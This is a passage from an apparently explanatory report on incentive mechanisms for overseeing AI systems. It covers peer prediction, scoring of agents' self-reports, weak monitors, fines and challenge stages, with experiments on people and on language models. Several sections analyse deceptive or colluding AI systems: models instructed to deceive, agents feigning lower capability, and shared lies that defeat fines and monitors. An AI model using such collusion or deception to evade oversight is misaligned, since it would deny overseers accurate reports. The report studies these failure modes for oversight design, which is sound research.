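| 1 | 3 | 0.91 | 1.50 for M&M's, 1.20 for gummy bears | about 46% all M&M's | about 5% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.50 for either | 36% all gummy bears | under 4% |
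| 3 | 4 | 0.90 | no equilibrium | under 5%, three players against one | none |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | under 2% all M&M's | none |

In version 1, everyone claimed M&M's at the start of only 8% of the games, so most of the groups that ended up doing so learned to during play. In version 2, the two uninformative equilibria paid the same, which might have made it harder to coordinate on one, but players wrote in the exit survey that they had coordinated by using the fact that gummy bears are slightly more common overall.

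In versions 3 and 4, the obvious alternatives to honesty were removed or gave low rewards, but people still did not become honest. Between 16% and 20% of the players were honest throughout, and no group settled on the honest equilibrium. In version 4 the average reward was 0.57, higher than the 0.50 for honesty.

The payment table for version 4 suggests how players could earn more than they would by being honest, according to this report's calculation. If three players claim M&M's and the fourth claims gummy bears, the three get 1.50 each and the fourth gets 0.10. The fourth could get 0.15 by switching, so this is not an exact equilibrium, but it is an approximate one for any ε of 0.05 or more. The four players average 1.15, more than twice what they would get by being honest. So even if a designer makes truth-telling pay more than the obvious exact equilibria, an approximate equilibrium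 may still pay more than truth-telling.

In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a fixed reward of 0.90 per round. Two thirds were honest in every round, although they had nothing to gain from it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, concludes from this that peer prediction made things worse by rewarding coordination on untruthful equilibria.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of payment, because people in the fifth version also saw no reports from others. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* adds that honesty took almost no effort in this game, and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, though a real surveyor would. Gao and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often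 when a related scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, rewarded honesty. Still, the experiment counts against the hope that people will settle on an honest equilibrium simply because it is honest.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t's answer is, first on its own and then after seeing participant s's answer. Participant s earns

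log Pr(answer of t | answer of s) − log Pr(answer of t).

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the other answers. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers, as in Kong and Schoenebeck's approach. The scheme can also reward the expert for accurate probabilities.

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues, a classical result, assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related. Honesty by participants and experts is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. This is partial implementation. Qiu and colleagues go further, writing that the scores give models an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. By this report's own deduction, if every participant gives the same fixed answer to every question and the expert expects it, each receives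 zero and cannot do better by deviating alone. If all participants swap their answers according to the same code and the expert has learned the code, they receive exactly as much as honest participants.

Theorem 2 allows the models to have different beliefs, drawn from a common distribution. With enough participants and experts, honesty is an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The theorem doesn't say whether other equilibria exist or how much they pay. It requires the numbers of experts m and participants n to satisfy

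m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ),

where I₀ bounds how informative one answer can be about another, L₀ bounds how far beliefs differ, |𝒜| is the number of possible answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With I₀ = L₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and four possible answers, this comes to about 1,930 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters it is about 1.6 million. These figures are the reference's own, and the bound may be far from tight, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

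The participants in that experiment were four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using 120,000 pairs without labels for which answers were correct. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

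The result shows that the scores can carry useful information about truthfulness. The researchers did not test whether training would lead to the honest equilibrium rather than another one. They collected the answers in advance, mostly from participants that were not trying to deceive, and the expert did not adapt to the participants.

The scheme often worked better with a weaker expert, because an expert that cannot solve the problem itself relies more on the other answers. A model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked at a ratio of more than 100. With a larger expert, however, wrong answers could score higher than correct ones. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, while an ordinary judge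 of that size reached 0.24. Scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics (correlation 0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only one participant deceiving alone, and they leave collusion for further research. In their early tests with an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million parameters, a participant usually scored higher by answering honestly than it would have by deceiving, even when three of the four were deceptive. Equilibrium depends on this second comparison, which suggests that this kind of deception was not an equilibrium. But the deceptive participants were following a prompt and had not learned to coordinate on the lies that would score best.

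### Scoring what agents say about themselves

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AI agents do. In their framework, an agent's type includes the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs and the information it will receive. When there are several agents, each one's type also includes its beliefs about the others. An agent can pretend to be less capable than it is, for instance by doing badly on a test, but not more capable. Agents report their types to the mechanism, which recommends actions and sets rewards. The mechanism must make it optimal for agents to report honestly and then follow the recommendations.

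Their Proposition 7 assumes that there are finitely many types, any agent can report any type, and any two types of the same agent have different beliefs about the others' types. If the agents report types t̂ and take recommended actions a, agent i's reward is

Λ[2βᵢ(t̂₋ᵢ) − Σ βᵢ²] − uᵢ(a, θ).

Here βᵢ is the belief for agent i's reported type, t̂₋ᵢ is the other agents' reports, and uᵢ is the payoff that the reported type would get from the actions. The bracket is the quadratic score. The last term cancels the agent's own preferences, and any action that was not recommended brings a reward of −∞. By Proposition 7, if there are at least two agents and Λ is large enough, this reward implements any rule that asks agents only for actions they can take.

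Bergemann and colleagues prove this by comparing what an agent loses and gains from a false report. The false report lowers the agent's expected score by Λ times the squared distance between two beliefs, a loss of at least Λδ for some positive δ. It can raise the rest of the payoff by at most a fixed amount M. If the other agents are honest and obedient, honesty is therefore optimal when Λ ≥ M/δ.

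They illustrate this with two agents, a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and types H and L. In state 1, both agents are H. In state 0, one is H and the other is L, and either could be the L. The human wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, but each agent always prefers action 1. If both report H, the mechanism recommends action 1 to both, and otherwise it recommends 0. An H agent believes that the other is H with probability 2/3, and an L agent is certain of it. The scores, before multiplying by Λ, are therefore:

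| Own report | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an H agent expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying, and an L agent expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the human gets the right actions every time and receives a payoff of 1.

The example has a second strict equilibrium, by the reference's calculation. Suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever their types. Agent 1 scores 1/9 and would score −1 by switching. Agent 2 scores 1 and would score 7/9 by switching. The reports never match, so both agents always take action 0, which is right only in state 0. The human's payoff falls from 1 to 1/2. Increasing Λ does not help because it multiplies all these scores by the same factor.

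Another equilibrium gives both agents higher scores than honesty does, again by the reference's own calculation. Honesty gives each agent 2/3 on average. If both agents always report H and always take action 1, even when the mechanism recommends 0, each scores 7/9 and the human again gets only 1/2. An agent that switched to reporting L would change the recommendation to 0, but the other would still take action 1, so the −∞ penalty would apply. A designer can remove this equilibrium by penalising each agent only for its own disobedience. An agent could then switch to L and score 1, since the other would follow the new recommendation. However, the equilibrium in which one agent always reports H and the other always reports L would remain.

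Bergemann and colleagues present the peer-scoring result as a benchmark. They do not claim to exclude bad equilibria, and they leave robust full implementation for future work. The reward also requires the designer to know each type's beliefs.

### Rewards with only one equilibrium

Their Proposition 8 does give a unique equilibrium, in a more favourable setting. Two agents observe a state θ, and each chooses a number. The human wants both numbers to equal θ, but agent i prefers θ + bᵢ. The designer does not know the biases b₁ and b₂, but knows that they lie on a particular decreasing curve, so that a positive bias in one agent goes with a negative bias in the other. Each agent's reward depends on the difference between the two numbers.

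If the biases are exact opposites, Bergemann and colleagues' formula reduces to a penalty for disagreement. Each agent loses (1/η − 1)/2 times the squared difference between the actions, where η is a small number the designer chooses. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3 and η = 0.1, the penalty is 4.5 times the squared difference. In the only Nash equilibrium, the agents choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03. The human's loss, the sum of the squared errors, is 0.0018, compared with 0.18 without the penalty, and it approaches zero as η does.

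Each agent prefers actions near θ as well as avoiding the penalty for disagreement, so its preferences vary with the state. The penalty therefore doesn't encourage the agents to agree on something arbitrary, as penalties for disagreement usually do. If the agents cared only about reward, choosing the same fixed number in every state would be an equilibrium. The curve is just as important, because if both biases were 0.3, as they might be for two copies of one model, both agents would choose θ + 0.3 and incur no penalty, but the human's loss would still be 0.18.

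Proposition 10 replaces the second agent with a weak monitor. A strong agent observes the state θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and prefers the action θ + b. The monitor observes the bias b but not θ, and has its own bias, w. The human knows only a limit on the size of w. The monitor chooses from a menu with one reward schedule for each possible b. The schedule for a bias b̂ subtracts 2b̂ times the action, which exactly cancels a bias of that size. It also allows two extreme actions, one far above 1 and one far below 0, with rewards that attract the strong agent only if the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule.

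Suppose b = 0.3, w = 0.1 and the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8. If the monitor chooses the schedule for 0.3, the strong agent chooses θ, and the monitor's expected loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The monitor would prefer θ + 0.1 and could try to get it by choosing the schedule for 0.2. This works when θ is below 0.9, but above 0.9 the strong agent jumps to 1.8. By this report's calculation, the monitor's expected loss rises to about 0.056, so it does better by choosing the schedule for 0.3. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the right schedule is the monitor's only optimal choice for every bias within the limit, and that the strong agent then takes the human's preferred action with probability one.

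The same extreme actions make the scheme sensitive to honest mistakes. If the monitor misread a bias of 0.3 as 0.25 and chose the schedule for 0.25, the strong agent would take the action 1.8 whenever θ exceeded 0.95, which happens one time in twenty.

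## Can small fines and random outcomes remove the bad equilibria?

Maskin's conditions apply to a designer who wants the right outcome with certainty. Accepting a probability just below one, such as 99%, lets the designer implement many more rules, which economists call virtual implementation. Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen in 1991, showed that this removes most of the restriction imposed by Maskin monotonicity.

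### Why a small chance of another outcome helps

Monotonicity requires a whistle-blower, someone who gains by challenging a false claim but not a true one. Solomon's rule has none when both women falsely say that Anna is the mother.

Suppose Solomon instead responds to the claim that Anna is the mother by holding a lottery. Anna gets the child with probability 98%, Beth gets him with 1%, and he dies with 1%. Beth may ask Solomon to move the last 1% from death to Anna. If Anna is the mother, Beth would rather the child die than go to Anna, so she has no reason to ask. If Beth is the mother, she would rather he go to Anna than die, so she asks, which now makes her a whistle-blower.

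The same method works whenever some player ranks a pair of outcomes differently in two states. If every outcome has some chance of occurring, moving a little probability from one outcome in the pair to the other creates the test allocation. Monotonicity then excludes only rules that prescribe different outcomes in states where everyone has the same preferences. The drawback in Solomon's case is that the child sometimes dies even when both women tell the truth.

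### The mechanism of Abreu and Matsushima

*Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) replaces Nash equilibrium with the repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if another one does better whatever the other players do. Deleting such strategies leaves a smaller game, in which more strategies may be dominated and can be deleted in turn. If each player ends up with a single strategy, those strategies form the game's only Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed.

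With three or more players and very weak restrictions on preferences, Abreu and Matsushima can virtually implement every target rule in this way. Their mechanism is finite and has no integer game. A simplified version, based partly on the description in Glazer and Perry's *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction* (1994), has four parts:

1. Each player reports its own preferences. With a small probability ε, the designer picks a player at random and gives it a prize that suits the preferences it reported. Together, these reports form the reference state.
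2. Each player also reports the whole state K times. The k-th reports settle slice k, which decides the outcome with probability (1 − ε)/K. If all players, or all but one, report the same state in a slice, the designer applies the target rule to that state. Otherwise, the slice gives an outcome fixed in advance.
3. The first player to depart from the reference state in a slice report pays a fine. If several players first depart in the same slice, each of them pays.
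4. A player also pays a much smaller fine for every slice report that differs from the reference state.

Suppose there are three players, and each can gain at most 10 by changing the whole outcome. A slice is then worth at most 10/K. If the larger fine is 0.5, it exceeds the value of a slice only if there are more than 20 slices. Let K be 21, so that a slice is worth at most 0.476, and let the smaller fine be 0.001. The deletion goes as follows:

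- **Round 1.** A player that misreports its own preferences gets a worse prize. If the expected loss exceeds any fines the lie could save, truthful reports dominate false ones, and the reference state is the true state.
- **Round 2.** Take any strategy that lies in slice 1, and change only that report to the truth. If another player lies in slice 1 too, the change costs at most 0.476 and saves the fine of 0.5, because the other player is now the first to depart. If nobody else lies there, a lone false report has no effect on the slice, so the change costs nothing and saves at least 0.001. The truth is better in both cases.
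- **Round 3.** All reports in slice 1 are now truthful, so a lie in slice 2 would be the first departure. The same comparison removes it.
- **Rounds 4 to 22.** The argument repeats for slices 3 to 21.

Only truthful strategies survive, and nobody pays a fine. A fine of 0.5 can protect an outcome worth 10 because each step of the argument concerns only one slice.

The lottery over prizes limits how small ε can be. Suppose a player the lottery picks loses at least 6 if it misreported its preferences. With three players, the average loss from lying is then 2ε. By the reference's calculation, this exceeds the maximum total fine of 0.521 only if ε is above 0.26, so the lottery would decide more than a quarter of outcomes. To reduce ε to 0.01, the designer has to keep the total fine below 0.02, which takes more than 500 slices, so greater accuracy requires a longer chain of reasoning.

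Abreu and Matsushima (1994), in *Exact Implementation*, removed the remaining chance of error by also deleting weakly dominated strategies, those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They again assume at least three players and allow arbitrarily small fines. The result of such deletions can depend on their order, but in these mechanisms it doesn't. Both theorems assume that the players know each other's preferences. Kunimoto and Serrano explain that without that knowledge, implementation by repeated deletion needs further conditions, including incentive compatibility.

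### What changes with two players

With three players, a lone liar cannot change the outcome of a slice, but with two, any disagreement leads to the outcome fixed in advance. A player who prefers that outcome could lie in every slice, pay the 0.5 fine once and gain up to 10. The argument above therefore works for two players only with a fixed outcome that neither ever prefers to the right one. As before, Solomon has no such outcome for Anna and Beth.

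The designer could instead charge the full fine separately for each slice, but 21 fines of 0.5 add up to 10.5, which is more than the outcome is worth and no longer small.

### Do people follow long chains of deletion?

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, doubted that players would reason through so many rounds of deletion when each involves so little money. Their example was a game that Sefton and Yavaş (1996) later tested in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*. Two players each choose red or blue. In the experimental version, each earns 480 points if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, though people nearly always choose red. The mechanism can make blue the only choice that survives deletion, but Glazer and Rosenthal expected players to choose red anyway.

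In *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal* (1992), Abreu and Matsushima defended repeated deletion as an accepted part of decision theory. They argued that simultaneous moves avoid the paradoxes critics had raised about what a player should conclude after seeing an opponent make an irrational move. They also suggested explaining the mechanism to the players, and their "gut instinct" was that it would not do badly in a careful experiment.

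The dispute matters for oversight because red is like a profitable lie that both players tell. Both earn more from red than from the designer's choice, and each expects the other to pick red.

Sefton and Yavaş divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces. Players submitted a whole sequence of colours at once, and the first to choose red was fined 90 points. In theory, this fine is enough to enforce blue throughout with 8 or 12 pieces, but not with 4. Thirty students took part in each session and played 14 paid rounds, with a different opponent each round. A second experiment used a fine of 160 and a game in which blue was better for both players but riskier.

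| Pieces | Does theory predict only blue? | All-blue sequences, red better for both | All-blue sequences, blue better but riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 29 of 30 in the last round | 43% over all paid rounds |
| 8 | yes | about 1 in 30 in the last seven rounds, 8 and 12 pieces together | none in the last round |
| 12 | yes | see above | 38% over all paid rounds |

In the first experiment, players typically chose blue for three or four pieces and then switched to red, however many pieces there were. Dividing the game into more pieces therefore reduced the share of blue choices, although in theory it strengthens the mechanism. Over 95% of sequences with 8 or 12 pieces contained at least one blue choice, so nearly everyone followed at least the first step of the argument.

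These players were not necessarily making a mistake, because the predicted strategy is worth following only if the opponent follows the whole chain too. By the reference's calculation, if there are 12 pieces and the opponent chooses blue four times and then red, a player earns 80 points by choosing blue throughout and 360 by switching to red one piece after the opponent.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, compared this mechanism with Glazer and Perry's sequential version. There, players choose in turn, seeing all earlier choices, and the last player to depart from the designer's choice pays the fine. Players can solve this version by reasoning backwards from the final move, which Glazer and Perry consider more intuitive. Katok and colleagues ran five sessions of each version, with 16 or 18 students per session. They used ten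 pieces and a fine of 50, in a game where the players' preferred match paid 200 and the designer's paid 100.

The predicted outcome occurred in 15% of simultaneous games and 10% of sequential ones. It became more common as players gained experience, rising from none of 43 games in the first paid round to 30% in the last in the simultaneous version, and from about 7% to 18% in the sequential version. Results varied widely between sessions. In the last seven rounds, two of the simultaneous sessions never produced the predicted outcome, while another produced it in 59% of games.

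Some settings need much shorter chains. In *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms*, Arya, Glover and Young (1995) give conditions under which two rounds of deletion are enough. In their mechanisms, the number of possible messages doesn't grow as the designer demands greater accuracy.

### Would AI systems follow them?

An AI system may be able to work through 22 rounds of deletion more easily than a student can. But unless it expects the other systems to do so too, it may face the same choice as the player who earns 80 instead of 360. A developer could test this by having models play the red and blue game with different numbers of pieces and recording where they first choose red, with and without an explanation of the mechanism.

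Training does not require the systems to work through the argument explicitly, but small fines cause a different problem for it. In the example with 21 slices, suppose all three systems report their own preferences truthfully but tell the same lie in every slice. If one system alone switches to the truth, the outcome does not change and that system saves at most 0.521. The shared lie is therefore an approximate equilibrium for any e of 0.521 or more. Accuracy of 99% requires fines below 0.02, and with fines that small the lie is an approximate equilibrium even when e is 0.02. Smaller fines are easier to impose but require more exact training.

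Shared interests also weaken the mechanism, by this report's own calculation. Suppose each of three systems gains 10 more from the wrong outcome than from the right one, and gives weight κ to the others' payoffs. System 1 lies from slice 1, system 2 lies from slice 2, and system 3 tells the truth. Only system 1 pays the fine of 0.5, and the outcome is wrong in every slice except the first.

To escape the fine, system 1 would have to wait until slice 3 before lying. System 2 would then pay instead, and slice 2 would give the right outcome, which costs each system 10/K. Ignoring the small fines, system 1 gains from waiting only if

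K > 20(1 + 2κ)/(1 − κ).

Breaking up this arrangement takes more than 80 slices at κ = 0.5 and more than 560 at κ = 0.9. At κ = 1, no number of slices is enough, because system 1 is as willing to pay the fine itself as to let its partner pay.

### Why fines need evidence

Fines and random rewards cost AI developers almost nothing. But the prizes in the first step can't reveal the state if the systems rank them the same way in every state. The lottery in the finite mechanism for Nash equilibrium has the same limitation.

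If the designer drops the lottery and uses the systems' first claims as the reference state, the fine for departing from that state gives each system a reason to repeat those claims, whether they are true or false. When neither preferences nor evidence varies with the state, the same strategies survive deletion in every state. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, point out that this limit holds under any solution concept.

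Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism uses evidence instead of preferences. It fully implements every rule that satisfies Ben-Porath and Lipman's measurability condition, provided that all players know the state, each can present all their evidence at once, and the designer knows an upper limit on how much the outcome matters to the players. The mechanism needs only two players and no integer game, and the result covers mixed equilibria. By contrast, they note that heavy fines for disagreement would be enough for partial implementation.

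Each player claims a state and presents evidence, and player 1's claim determines the outcome. For example, a construction firm and an environmental organization both know whether a project poses a low, medium or high risk. The firm always wants the project to go ahead, and the organization always wants to stop it. If the risk is medium or high, the firm can prove that it is not low. If the risk is high, both can prove that too.

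Suppose the true risk is medium, and the outcome is worth at most 1 to each party. The fines remove three kinds of lie in turn:

- If the organization claims "low", the firm can refute it, and the organization then has to pay the firm 5. The firm therefore presents its proof, and the organization does better by telling the truth.
- Nobody can refute a claim of "high", but nobody can present the proof that would exist if it were true. Whoever makes the claim pays 2 for lack of support. Unsupported claims also trigger a small fine that shrinks as a player presents more evidence, so both parties present everything they have. This fully supports a claim of "medium", and the liar can avoid the fine of 2 by switching to it.
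- If the firm claims "low" and hides its proof, the organization's claim of "medium" lacks support. The small fine again leads the firm to present its proof. The firm also pays 1 because the two claims disagree about what evidence it should have, so it does better by claiming "medium".

The second step needs the small fine. Without it, the firm might withhold its proof, and a player who switched to the truth would still pay a penalty for an unsupported claim.

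With at least three players, Banerjee and colleagues can make the fines arbitrarily small by adding slices. They let the evidence mechanism decide the outcome with a small probability and scale down its fines to match, which makes the first claims truthful. Each player then pays a fine if its next report differs from a neighbour's first claim, and the slices follow as before. If the outcome is worth at most 10 and no player may pay more than 0.5 in total, this takes more than 40 slices, by the reference's own calculation.

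This combination avoids the loss of accuracy in the earlier example. The evidence mechanism gives the right outcome whenever the designer uses it, so the final outcome is always right. A player's first claim also has no effect on its own fines in the slices, so the first stage doesn't need to outweigh those fines. However, when fines are small, a player still gains little by abandoning a shared lie, and the argument again assumes that players optimize exactly.

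AI systems may need a lot of computation to find evidence. Banerjee and colleagues show that the version with large fines still works when presenting evidence is costly, as long as the designer knows the maximum cost and raises the fines accordingly.

### Evidence that turns up only some of the time

A system searching a program for security flaws may find one on some runs but not others. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (Banerjee and Chen, 2022) studies players who know the state but not what evidence the others will have.

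In their example, a court has to award damages. The plaintiff sometimes has a document that rules out low damage. She has it 60% of the time if the damage is medium and 40% of the time if it is high. No evidence can rule out high damage. When the damage is medium, a plaintiff who has the document can withhold it one time in three. She then presents it 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of the time, the same as if the damage were high. The court cannot tell the two cases apart, even though she has the document more often when the damage is medium.

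Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception. They prove that a rule can be fully implemented, whatever the players' preferences, if and only if it prescribes the same outcome for any two states linked by a perfect deception that no evidence can refute. The system searching for flaws faces the same limit. It can imitate a less successful search by hiding some of what it finds, but it cannot present proofs it doesn't have.

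If a lie has only a 10% chance of being refuted, a mechanism that fines only refuted lies could need a fine ten times the value of the outcome. Banerjee and Chen avoid such large fines by asking each player to forecast whether its neighbour will refute the agreed state. If a player forecasts that refutation is possible, the incentive to present all evidence takes effect, and cross-checks then push the claims towards the truth. The fines need only be about as large as the value of the outcome.

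The mechanism uses bets to handle lies that no single piece of evidence can refute. Suppose someone claims that a deck of cards is complete, but another player knows that a black card is missing. That player can accept a bet that pays $0.99 if a randomly drawn card is red and costs $1 if it is black. The bet loses half a cent on average with a full deck and gains about 1.5 cents if the card is missing. A player who optimizes exactly will take it only when the claim is false, but one trained only to within 2 cents of the optimum may never take it.

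## Does adding a stage for challenges remove the bad equilibria?

Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player would not carry out. When players move in turn, a theorist can exclude these equilibria by requiring strategies to be optimal at every position in the game, including those that play never reaches. Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, showed that under this requirement a designer who adds a stage for challenges can fully implement nearly any rule, monotonic or not. Their result assumes that the players know the state exactly, and small doubts about it can bring the bad equilibria back.

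### Strategies that are optimal after every history

A history is the list of moves the players have made so far. Write g(m; h) for the outcome if play continues from history h according to the strategies m. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in state θ if

uᵢ(g(m; h), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ; h), θ) for every player i, every alternative strategy mᵢ′ and every history h.

A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy this only at the start of the game.

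### A buyer, a seller and a test offer

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) explains the method with an example from Oliver Hart and John Moore. A seller has a good that is worth either 10 or 14 to a buyer. Both know the value, but a court cannot verify it. They want a contract under which they always trade and the buyer pays what the good is worth.

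This rule is not monotonic. If the value rises from 10 to 14, buying at 10 becomes more attractive to the buyer, and the seller, who cares only about money, ranks it as before. That outcome has fallen in nobody's ranking, yet the right price is now 14. By Maskin's theorem, no mechanism fully implements the rule in Nash equilibrium. The following mechanism does so in subgame-perfect equilibrium:

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". After "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
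2. After "low", the seller can let the report stand, in which case the buyer pays 10 and the game ends. Otherwise she challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 and receives a test offer to buy the good for 6. If he accepts, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 9, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the good.

The payoffs after a challenge are these, counting the good as worth the same to whoever gets it:

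| | Good worth 14 | Good worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts the test offer | buyer −1, seller 15 | buyer −5, seller 15 |
| Buyer refuses | buyer −2, seller −2 | buyer −4, seller −4 |

The buyer has to pay the fine either way, so he accepts when the good is worth 14 and refuses when it is worth 10. The seller can predict this, so she knows that challenging a lie brings her 15 instead of 10, while challenging a true report costs her 4. A buyer who lies about a good worth 14 therefore ends up with −1 instead of the 0 he would get by telling the truth. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, he reports truthfully and the seller never challenges.

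The game also has a bad Nash equilibrium in which the buyer always reports "low" and plans to refuse any test offer, so the seller doesn't challenge. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium because, once challenged, a buyer with a good worth 14 would lose 1 by refusing.

### Why nearly any rule can be implemented this way

In Maskin's mechanism, the whistle-blower's ranking of the announced outcome against some other outcome has to differ between the true state and the announced one. In the staged mechanism, the ranking that differs can be between two outcomes that the rule never selects, such as buying at 6 and tossing a coin.

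For any outcome a that is right in state θ but wrong in θ′, Moore and Repullo's general condition requires a chain of outcomes from a to a pair x and y. At each link, some player likes the next outcome no better than the current one in state θ. At the end, some player likes x at least as well as y in θ but strictly prefers y in θ′. Nobody therefore gains by challenging a when θ is the true state, but when θ′ is the true state, the last player's preference for y gives another player a reason to challenge.

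Such a chain exists for almost every rule if the players all want more of some divisible good, such as money, and the mechanism never needs more than three stages. With two players, the designer also needs an outcome that is bad enough for both, and can create one by wasting some of the good. The mechanisms for the general case still contain integer games, and Moore and Repullo offer them to show what is possible rather than what is realistic.

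Their mechanism for players who can pay each other is much simpler. Each player in turn reports its own preferences, and another player may challenge the report. The challenged player then chooses between two options. It prefers one if the report is true and the other if the challenge is true. Large fines deter false reports and false challenges. For each player, only one other player needs to know its preferences.

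### A signal that is wrong one time in a hundred

Now suppose the buyer and seller each see only a signal of the good's value. In one example, Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues set their measure of doubt at 0.01, which makes the seller's signal wrong about one time in a hundred and the buyer's about one in ten thousand.

If the buyer always reports truthfully, a seller who saw a high signal and hears "low" will conclude that her own signal was wrong. If both values were equally likely initially, she considers it 99.5% likely that the good is worth 10. She would lose by challenging, so she lets the report stand. A buyer with a high signal can foresee this, report "low" and pay 10 for a good worth 14. So truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium, however small the doubt about the good's value.

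Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, as the doubt shrinks to zero, no sequence of equilibria approaches the one in which both parties follow their signals. The outcomes can still be nearly right. In one equilibrium, by this reference's own calculation, a buyer with a high signal lies about 2.8% of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges about 81% of the low reports she hears. The occasional lies give her a reason to challenge, and the risk of being challenged keeps the buyer from lying more often. Partial implementation therefore still holds approximately in this example.

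Full implementation fails under a different pattern of errors, in which the two signals disagree almost only when the good is worth 10. In the bad equilibrium, the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, the buyer would take it as a sign that she had seen a low signal. With the doubt at 0.01, even a buyer who saw a high signal would then consider it 99.3% likely that the good is worth 10, so he would refuse the test offer. The seller expects this, so she prefers to stay silent and receive 10.

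This is the same bad Nash equilibrium, except that the buyer would now carry out his threat. It is a sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's strategy to be optimal after every history given that player's beliefs. After an unexpected move, those beliefs must be ones that Bayes' rule could produce if everyone occasionally made mistakes.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If a finite staged mechanism fully implements a non-monotonic rule when the players know the state, then some arbitrarily small doubts about the state give it a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. The proof starts from an equilibrium that gives the right outcome in one state. By Maskin's argument, the same strategies are a Nash equilibrium in some other state where that outcome is wrong. The right kind of doubt then makes the threats that support this second equilibrium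 credible. A designer who requires robustness to every small doubt is therefore still limited to monotonic rules, as in Maskin's theorem, even after adding stages.

*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that this requirement is too strong. It argues that players typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only uncertainty consistent with this assumption.

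The restriction makes a large difference in the example, by the reference's own calculation. Suppose the buyer knows the value exactly and the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred. A buyer whose good is worth 14 then accepts the test offer whatever he thinks the seller saw, so the bad equilibrium disappears. But with a fine of 9, a buyer whose good is worth 10 loses 4 whether he reports "high" or tells the truth and faces a challenge. This tie allows another bad equilibrium, in which he always reports "high". Lowering the fine slightly, say to 8.5, leaves only one equilibrium, in which the buyer lies about 3% of the time when the good is worth 14.

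### Reporting at the same time

Truth-telling breaks down because the seller hears the buyer's report before deciding whether to challenge it, and trusts it more than her own signal. In 2023, Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening designed a mechanism with simultaneous reports to withstand small doubts.

A variant of the example, constructed for this reference, shows how simultaneous reports can help. The buyer again knows the value, the seller's signal is wrong one time in a hundred, and the fine is 8.5. Both now report the value at the same time. If their reports match, they trade at the reported value. If the buyer says "low" and the seller says "high", this counts as a challenge, and the test offer follows. If the buyer says "high" and the seller says "low", the buyer pays 14, the seller receives 10, and a third party keeps the remaining 4.

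- A buyer whose good is worth 10 does better by reporting "low" whatever the seller does.
- A seller with a low signal therefore reports "low", because a challenge would almost certainly fail. A seller with a high signal expects at least 13.8 from reporting "high" and exactly 10 from reporting "low".
- A buyer whose good is worth 14 now faces a challenge 99% of the time if he lies. He expects to lose about 0.46 by lying, so he tells the truth.

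Both parties report what they know, and this reasoning rules out any other behaviour. The seller's wrong signals still lead to a wrong payment or a needless challenge one time in a hundred.

### What people did in the laboratory

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a similar mechanism on 348 students at the University of Melbourne. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer and a seller traded a container worth 70 or 20 to the buyer. The buyer and seller each privately saw a ball drawn from the container. In ten rounds the ball's colour always revealed the value, and in the other ten it indicated the correct value 95% or 90% of the time, depending on the session.

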